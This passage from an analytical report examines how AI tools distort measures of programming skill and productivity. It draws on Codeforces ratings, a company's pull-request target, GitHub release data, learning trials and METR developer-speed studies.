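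The site later removed many of the suspicious solutions and, according to an October update from SirOcylder, rolled back the ratings. A rollback can return points to people who lost them, but nobody can know how those who got stuck on G would have done on F. A reply under the post, apparently by Um_nik, calls some of the removal methods "very questionable" and says there might have been several false positives. Pan and colleagues give a more reassuring account of the other site.

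### Codeforces ratings for AI models

Rating AI models on the Codeforces scale depends on difficulty estimates for individual problems. A problem's difficulty is the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it, so researchers can estimate a model's rating from which problems it solves. Zheng and colleagues do this in LiveCodeBench Pro, a growing collection of problems from Codeforces and other contests.

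The result depends heavily on the test conditions. Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high a rating of 2116, whereas OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 603 points means an expected score of 0.97. Another version of the model rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Human contestants can also submit more than once, but Codeforces penalizes their wrong answers, so ten attempts without a penalty are an advantage.

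A model's rating is also a weaker guide to its abilities than a person's rating is. Zheng and colleagues found that human contestants perform fairly evenly across types of problem, while the models of early 2025 did not. The model o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on combinatorics, but most of the models they compared fell below 1500 on game theory and other problems that depend on a single unexpected insight. A round with more game theory would therefore lower a model's rating even if the problems were no harder for people.

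Contestants' use of AI can distort this scale too, because the difficulty estimates come from their results. Suppose a problem has a true difficulty of 2400, so about 5% of honest contestants rated 1900 would solve it. If 10% of the 1900-rated contestants use a model that solves it, nearly 15% of the group will get it right, and the problem's estimated difficulty will be only about 2200. A developer whose model solves the problem would then get less credit because contestants had already used models to solve it.

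### Whether setters write problems against AI

Some models did worse on problems from the second quarter of 2025 than on those from the first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a language model from Nvidia, compares several systems on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from both quarters. Its main model solved 39.2% of the medium problems from the first quarter but 27.6% of those from the second. The scores of two other Nvidia models fell from 31.0% to 23.2% and from 16.3% to 10.5%. One possible reason is that setters had begun to write problems that are difficult for AI.

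The interviews offer some support for this. Three of the seven problem setters Pan and colleagues spoke to said setters should replace any problem in an easy or teaching contest that a model can solve instantly. Two others said that stopping AI use was the site's job. Some setters also said they now prefer easy problems that require a short piece of reasoning to ones that a standard template can solve.

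Um_nik states that the Codeforces rules for authors and co-ordinators contain nothing about making problems, easy or hard, resistant to language models, and doubts that such a rule will ever appear. In the comments, one user insisted that some co-ordinators still rejected problems that AI could solve, and another replied that this information was a year or two out of date. A co-ordinator wrote that they had never rejected a problem for this reason and wouldn't know which problems were AI-proof.

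Both accounts can be true, since individual setters can avoid certain problems without being told to. But it is hard to see why setters without a rule or an agreed test would have changed their habits enough from one quarter to the next to cause such a large drop.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues published for medium problems are all consistent with a set of 71 problems. If each quarter had about that many, the fall from 39.2% to 27.6% is only about one and a half times its standard error. Several models' scores fell together, but this is weak evidence against chance, because the models all attempted the same problems and a selection that happened to be hard would lower all their scores.

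The models may also have seen more of the older problems, or discussions of them, during training. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 did much worse on Codeforces problems from after 2022, possibly because it had memorised older ones. The difficulty estimates could also contribute. If AI-assisted contestants make a medium problem look easier than it is, the problem may be classed as easy, which leaves the medium group with a larger share of problems that models fail. This reclassification can't be the whole explanation, because the models' results on easy problems also fell slightly.

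As with the picoCTF challenges, people working without AI could try both sets of problems. If only the models did worse on the newer set, the problems would have become harder specifically for AI. This might not have been deliberate, since the mix of topics could have changed.

When setters screen their problems with a model and keep the ones it can't solve, the next model faces an unusually unfavourable selection, so its rating will understate how well it does on contest problems in general. Screening probably won't protect human contests for long. The problems in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final were unusually hard even for that event, and OpenAI's system was stuck on two of them for hours, but it eventually solved both. According to The Decoder, a member of OpenAI's team said the system couldn't have solved most of the set six months earlier.

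## What company and GitHub data show about code counts

A company's code records don't show whether a change was worth making, whereas in a programming contest an automatic judge checks every solution. Researchers therefore test whether code counts are still meaningful by comparing counts from different stages of the work. For example, they compare the number of pull requests (PRs) with the number later reverted, or the number of commits with the number of finished releases.

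### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers the order mentioned earlier, to double output with AI within twelve months. The company would measure progress by merged PRs per engineer per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The records also show who used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code each month, and how heavily. The company set no spending limit on these tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to try doubling output.

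The earliest users already opened far more PRs than their coworkers before they took up AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. To avoid this, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method that Cui and colleagues applied to Freelancer.com. They compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a ratio of 1.3, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, a ratio of 1.1. The estimated effect is 1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18, an increase of about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers took up AI at different times, which helps to separate the effect of AI from anything that affected everyone at once.

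Developers opened about 12% more PRs when they started using AI, and the effect grew as they used it more. By April 2026 they were opening about 1.46 times as many PRs as before. The later growth is less certain than the initial jump because He et al. measured use by the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated, and people who open more PRs accumulate more lines for that reason alone. The heaviest quarter of users opened about three times as many PRs as before, while the lightest users showed no increase.

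The estimate is valid only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Adopters' output was steady in the months before they took up AI, which supports this assumption, but anyone who started using AI just as a big project began would still distort the estimate. By 2026, there were also few colleagues who didn't use AI left for comparison. The main analysis puts the average effect after adoption at 22%, without accounting for the effect growing with use. Two stricter methods, which never use earlier adopters as the comparison group, put it at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI raised the number of PRs than of the size of the increase.

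Developers who didn't use AI had the same target as everyone else, which also helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of the target. Once He and colleagues adjusted for AI use, PR counts were only about 10% higher after the email than before it. Few people, then, seem to have inflated the count just because the company had started tracking it. The target may still have had a large indirect effect by leading people to take up AI.

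### One rise, four multiples

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the size of the increase depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Multiple by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect of a developer's own AI use on PRs opened | 1.46 |
| PRs opened per active developer | 2.09 |
| PRs merged per engineer, including months with none | 2.31 |
| PRs opened across the company | 3.1 |

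The company-wide figure is the largest because more people were opening PRs. Dividing 3.1 by 2.09 gives nearly 1.5, so the number of active developers had apparently grown by about half. A manager who presented the 3.1 as a productivity gain from AI would be including the effect of having more developers.

The 2.31 figure comes from the measure the chief technology officer had chosen. It is higher than 2.09 because it includes months in which an engineer produced little or nothing, which were more common at the start.

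Only the 1.46 figure is meant to isolate the effect of a developer's own AI use. The rest of the rise to 2.09 came in early 2026, among both users and non-users. He and colleagues can't tell how much of this shared increase was due to AI, for example through automated reviewers that sped up everybody's PRs. They conclude that AI's effect on the number of PRs lies between the two figures. The shared increase could also include a late response to the target, since the deadline was only a few months away.

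### Signs that the count kept some of its meaning

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work, since the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Wordier code could explain part of this. If AI-generated code were 20% larger, as the Jellyfish executive reported for other companies, that alone would have raised the median from 35 to 42. The number of files in each PR is better evidence against splitting, because it stayed about the same and wordier code wouldn't affect it.

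The extra PRs don't look like filler either. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many PRs overall, including 2.6 times as many bug fixes, 2.1 times as many new features and 1.9 times as much routine maintenance. This classification relies mostly on titles, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. Of the AI-labelled PRs, 78% fitted one of the categories, compared with 63% of the others. The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because developers may have been fixing old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

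Developers were active on more days, but the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The average rose from 14.1 days a month to 15.2 by the end.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose by 1.4 times, less than PRs as a whole. In the earlier finding, engineers who merged AI-written PRs did not open disproportionately many bug fixes afterwards. Together, these results make a sudden fall in quality unlikely, but neither would reveal code that works now and is hard to change later.

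### Review passes to machines

The number of PRs grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company came to rely on AI reviewers, and the share of PRs that any human reviewed fell to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half, so a larger proportion of human reviews contained no comments.

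Since the total number of PRs also grew, these percentages are easier to understand as counts. The table assumes that the shares and the growth in volume start from the same period.

| | Before, per 100 PRs | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

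A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. Letting AI approve minor changes may also be sensible. The records can't show whether the AI reviewers caught as many mistakes as the people they replaced.

The figures for speed became misleading too. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time merged PRs took from first commit to merge. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because fewer PRs waited for comments from a human reviewer. Among PRs that received such comments, the 90th percentile was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

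The PR count also became a worse measure of how much the company's reviewers had to check, because about a third of PRs no longer involved a human reviewer.

### Review at other companies

The same bottleneck appears in a much larger set of companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from 718 Jellyfish customers. Coding activity rose, but software output rose by less. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that an update in November covered 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

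Chen and Stratton's result on revisions differs from what He and colleagues found. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written PRs took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. The company may be unusual, or its reviewers may have asked for fewer changes because they had twice as many PRs to review.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more PRs but completed only 21% more tasks, or about 1.6 times as many PRs per task. Their review time was 91% higher. These figures come from a vendor and may partly reflect which teams adopt AI, but they suggest that the amount of work a PR represents can change, even without considering releases.

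AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Developers who used AI for reviews were no less likely to struggle with review volume. This is a correlation, and developers with too much to review may be more likely to use AI, so the tools may still help.

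### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, through to the release of a new version. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted one of three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a pull request.

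The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed. The last column adds the three effects to a starting value of 1.

| What is counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
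| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| PRs | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Repositories (projects) worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues calculated the 17.3 figure by averaging each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely writes code counts as much as someone who writes it all day. The figure doesn't mean that developers as a group now write seventeen times as much code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their total rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, the number of lines changed rose by about 13,000% among the least active tenth of developers and fell by 3% among the most active tenth.

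The cumulative column also combines different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted it in 2022, and the others from developers who adopted agents in 2025. Demirer and colleagues did not observe any single group going through all three stages.

### How they chose the comparison group

Developers often try a new tool when starting a project, when they would have written more code anyway. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a PR on the same date or in the same week one year earlier. That developer also had to have made a similar number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks and never visibly adopted any of the tools. Using the previous year reduces the risk that the comparison group was privately using the same tool, but any other change between the two years could look like an effect of AI.

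As a check, the researchers applied the same method to people who had adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on different computers. If the matching worked perfectly and Docker had no effect on productivity, the result would be zero.

| What is counted | Docker | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +183% | +228% | +741% |
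| Commits | +23% | +36% | +109% |
| PRs | +22% | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +12% | +10% | +20% |

Docker may make developers more productive, so its figures are best read as an upper limit on the bias. Even so, the interactive agents' effect on commits is far too large for a busy period to explain. Their effect on releases is much less certain. Demirer and colleagues write that tools without AI have much smaller effects at every stage, but autocomplete's effects on PRs and releases were no larger than Docker's.

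The release and commit figures also describe different groups of developers. The commit figures cover nearly everyone who took up Claude Code, but the release figures include only the 16% or so who had worked on a project with a release in the weeks before adoption. If these developers are more active than average, their commits probably rose by less than 109%.

Releases are also usually the work of a team. Demirer and colleagues counted the projects that a developer had recently worked on and that published a release in a given week. If one of a project's ten equally active contributors adopts AI and doubles their commits, the project's total commits rise by only 10%. Its releases should then rise by no more than about 10%, even if review and testing cause no delay. This dilution could explain some of the fall from 2.8 to 1.3.

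The data also cover only public repositories, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for sale or for their own use. Using GitHub's internal records, Demirer and colleagues estimated that they could identify only about a quarter of the people who used autonomous agents, although they could see most of those people's agent use. The finding that output rises less than coding activity is still fairly well supported, because Chen and Stratton also found it in private company data with a different method, but the exact ratio of commits to releases is not well supported.

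### New apps and how much people use them

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. On Google's Play Store, a long decline in new apps partly reversed, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

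Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so for its apps they counted ratings instead. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores for which they had these figures. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

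They conclude that the new apps did not even help people find something better suited to their tastes, because a larger share of these apps failed to reach an audience. But the number of apps that succeed can rise even as the share falls. If 21% of 40,000 new apps reach ten ratings, 8,400 apps succeed. At 14%, any month with more than 60,000 new apps would exceed that number. Some people may therefore have found useful niche apps, even though total use stayed flat.

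Use may have stayed flat because the apps were bad, or because people have limited time and a new app can be hard to find among twice as many others. Demirer and colleagues accept that they can't separate these explanations. Under either one, the number of apps published has become a worse guide to how much software people use.

### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the weaker effect on releases with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. When it is very high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. When it is close to zero, a stage needs both in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs a frame and wheels.

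If the output of the earlier stage is multiplied by A while human effort stays fixed, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

[w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here s is the elasticity and w is the weight of the earlier stage's output. Suppose s is 0.25, so that r is −3, and both inputs have a weight of 0.5. If AI doubles the supply of code, A^r is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The expression in brackets is then 0.5625, and final output rises by 21%.

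| Code supplied | Final output | Code per unit of final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 7.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Doubling the amount of code gives most of the possible gain in output, and a tenfold increase gives nearly all of it. A manager who assumed that output had grown in proportion to code would report a tenfold improvement when output had risen by about a quarter.

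The GitHub estimates fit better with a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage than with the example's equal weights. A single stage can then multiply output by up to 1.59, but each of the five steps from lines of code to releases reduces the gain. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the model predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. In the model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

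The model is more useful for explaining how a bottleneck works than for measuring one. Demirer and colleagues fitted its two parameters to five numbers, all from the autocomplete results, and assumed that the parameters are the same at every stage. Docker produced a similar decline from lines to releases, so the elasticity of 0.25 may partly describe what happens when someone starts a new project.

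Assuming that human effort is fixed also makes the limit look firmer than it is. A company whose engineers spend less time writing code can have them spend more time reviewing it. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly recommends moving resources towards the later stages. AI can also take over some of the later work, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

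### Why old comparisons fail without gaming

The additional commits contain code that a person or an AI wrote for a project, and most of the GitHub developers probably had no manager rewarding them for commits. Yet if commits rise by a factor of 2.8 and releases by a factor of 1.3, a project that used to make 100 commits per release would now make about 210.

Suppose an investor learned a few years ago that 100 commits usually meant one release, and now sees a project make 200 commits in a month. The investor would conclude that the project had done enough work for two releases, but by the new ratio it isn't quite enough for one. The investor would be wrong even though nobody had padded the count, because the old ratio summarised how people used to work. Lucas gave the same reason for distrusting old economic coefficients.

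Some of the change could come from developers committing their work more often, which would raise the number of commits without adding anything to the product. Demirer and colleagues reply that the average commit did not get smaller after people adopted AI, and that more frequent commits would make the later counts look better. The steady commit size is some evidence against this explanation, though if AI also made code wordier, developers could have split their work into more commits without the average size falling. More frequent commits would make the step from lines to commits look better, as they say, but would widen the gap between commits and releases.

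Comparing people within the same month avoids the problem of an outdated ratio only if they use AI to a similar extent. At the company with the doubling target, the heaviest users tripled their PRs while the lightest users gained nothing, so a ranking of engineers by PRs in April 2026 would have depended heavily on who used AI most. The ranking could still have been fair if the heaviest users had also delivered the most value, but He and colleagues had no data on what the added code accomplished. Randomised trials prevent people's choice to use AI from skewing the comparison, though they usually measure speed on particular tasks.

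A company could estimate a new ratio of commits to releases, but it would have to re-estimate it as AI tools changed. By the GitHub estimates, autocomplete raised commits per release by about 23%, and adding interactive agents brought the increase to 88%. The ratio could fall again if AI became as good at testing and releasing software as it is at writing code.

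## Controlled trials that compare assisted results with skill or time

A company's records can't show how an engineer who took up AI would have done without it. An experimenter can randomly choose who gets AI, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The experimenter can also test people without AI afterwards and compare those scores with the ones they earned using it.

Random assignment doesn't help much if the outcome is a weak metric. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three randomised experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that those experiments measured productivity by pull requests, commits and software builds. The experiments are good evidence that AI raised the counts, but they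 don't show how much the extra changes were worth.

### Practice grades and later exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured skill separately from assisted performance. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, the same model with extra instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI. All the students then sat an exam without AI. The table sets the average grade of the group that practised without AI to 100.

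| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | close to 100 |

A school that looked only at practice grades would conclude that both tools had helped, when one had done harm. GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, but its students' practice grades more than doubled without a matching gain in the exam. These are group averages, so they don't show whether the students with the best practice grades in each group also did best in the exam.

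*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after a session of about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, online participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that would give the answer on request, but the researchers removed it without warning before three final problems. The AI group solved 57% of those final problems, and the control group solved 74%.

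Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in the design. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. But participants with AI could pass this check without knowing any fractions, so the researchers had unintentionally treated an assisted score as evidence of unassisted skill. Together with a test of attention, the check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. The better estimate comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers screened everyone before giving anyone AI and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

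Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in effort. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, and they could skip any problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose differently probably also differed in ability or motivation. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group, even though neither group had any help. However, Liu and colleagues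 found no significant differences between these groups on three easy problems beforehand.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's trial involved 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took, without AI, a 27-point quiz on Trio.

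All 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. But the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the quiz, about 15% of the available points, though the paper's summary gives 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the other group, according to The Decoder's reading of the paper's chart, and that difference could easily be chance.

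Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
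| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The group without AI averaged about 65%, so the groups in the last three rows did at least as well. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the table can't establish which approach is best for learning. It does show that speed can be a very poor measure of understanding. Ranking the groups by time, as competitions do when the leading teams tie on points, would have put the people who had AI write everything first.

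Another limitation is that the quiz covered concepts participants had used only minutes earlier, as Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out. The trial did not test whether the gap lasted or whether the AI users would have caught up the next time they needed Trio.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping AI out of the control group. In their first pilot, 35% of the people they had asked to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Such cheating makes AI's effect look smaller. If AI lowers a quiz score by 15 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the measured difference will be only about 11 points. These participants cheated even though they had no ranking to gain, so organisers of online contests may face more of it.

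*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* reports on a later trial in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers each worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median share of the task completed more than doubled, but the median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. At least half the participants therefore had a perfect score without AI, so harder questions might have revealed a larger gap.

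### Whether assisted scores rank people by skill

A recruiter who compares candidates needs to know whether the more skilled person still gets the higher score when both use AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who took a 12-question quiz on web programming and then had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly gave some students a coding agent that edited their files directly, and the others a chatbot that offered only short, generic code snippets.

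Among chatbot users, those with higher quiz scores built better websites. Among agent users, quiz scores did not predict website quality, because nearly everyone's website scored highly. The floor model, in which people submit the machine's work if it is better than their own, predicts this result when the machine outperforms almost everyone. A harder task might have produced larger differences between the agent users' results, and the trial had so few participants that it could have missed a weak relationship.

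Balepur and colleagues also asked the students about the code they had just submitted. Agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions. But students who had done well on the first quiz still did better than their peers, whichever tool they had used, so the answers still indicated who knew web programming even though the websites no longer did. When the students added features with only the chatbot's help, the agent users did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

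In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report that people who scored higher with AI help tended to score lower without it. Participants finished one game of Othello with an AI assistant, then two similar games alone. The assistant had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked. Among the 97 people who completed all three games, the correlation between assisted and unassisted scores was −0.31. Using a cut-off at the median, 11 of the 29 people who won the assisted game (38%) later did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who didn't win it (66%).

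People who asked the assistant for the move tended to do better with it and worse without it, while those who explained their own reasoning tended to do better alone. Li and colleagues call these findings associations, because people who like to think a position through may already talk to an assistant differently.

There is little reason to expect a negative correlation in most contests. Li and colleagues excluded people who called themselves skilled players, so their participants probably differed less in ability than entrants in a typical contest. When skill varies little, differences in how people use the AI affect the ranking more. Among entrants ranging from beginners to experts, assisted scores could still rank people roughly correctly.

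*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared individuals' speed in a trial with logic puzzles to their later speed without AI. For people who used AI, speed while it was available overestimated later speed by an average of 0.22 correct answers a minute. For people who didn't use it, the earlier speed underestimated the later one by 0.15, as one would expect if they were still improving. People for whom AI was cheap to use also improved less than those who had none, but the evidence for this was weak (a one-sided test at the 10% level).

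### Trials that found no loss of skill

Not every trial finds that people do worse when they lose access to AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had worked on a problem with AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. However, the questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same problem, so participants may just have remembered what the AI had told them. The researchers prefer the term "carry over" to "learning".

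*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but made no detectable difference afterwards. Li and colleagues similarly found no reliable difference between their AI users and 100 people who had played without AI.

These results count against the idea that brief AI use always damages skill, though small trials can miss small effects. But if AI raises people's scores without changing their skill, treating those scores as a measure of unassisted skill will still overestimate it. In the Othello study, the assisted score even gave the wrong direction, though there was no sign that AI had made people worse at the game.

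### METR's trials of developer speed

An employer who doesn't care how well people work alone may still want to know whether AI makes them faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured this directly in two trials (METR, 2026). Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. Because they defined each task before learning whether AI was allowed, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces, as someone can with pull requests.

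The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools have since changed so much that this result is mainly of historical interest. A more lasting lesson is that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, believing it had made them faster.

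METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR had a more serious reason to distrust the figures. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit developers.

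Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 80% on four of them and by 10% on the other six, an average saving of 38%. If the developer withholds the first four tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to estimate how large the bias might be. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who gained the most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20%. This is a useful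 illustration but not an upper limit, because the missing tasks could have had much larger gains than TFD assumed. A task that takes two hours instead of 20, for example, saves 90% of the time.

The recorded times had also become harder to interpret. If a developer runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, each task took an hour to complete but used an average of only 20 minutes of the developer's time. Some developers said they produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so the work done with and without AI wasn't always the same. Others often failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

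Estimating the time AI saves requires developers to do some work without it, and they had become less willing to do that. Automation had therefore weakened a direct measure of speed as well as the proxies. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

### Later METR estimates

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. These figures differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a fairly unimportant interactive dashboard that would once have taken days. Time saved per task can therefore grow faster than useful output, as the number of commits can.

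Both survey figures could be too high, given how badly developers misjudged their own speed in the first trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier result. METR also warns that trials may become more expensive as work without AI takes relatively longer. At $50 an hour, a task costs $100 if it takes two hours with AI and $1,000 if it takes 20 hours without.

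A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), each participant had either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same program for training a language model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

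Participants couldn't choose a task to suit the AI, and a computer could measure the outcome. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one model with another, so an employer can't learn from it how much faster people work with AI than without it. One could try to link several such comparisons by multiplying their gains. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were unaided, the two gains together would make them 2.7 times as fast, provided both applied to the same kind of work. Measuring the first gain would still require people who worked without AI.

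To assess a whole company, METR relied on records and judgement in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. There was no comparison group, and benchmark scores are a proxy for useful progress.

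### Rankings, incentives and years of use

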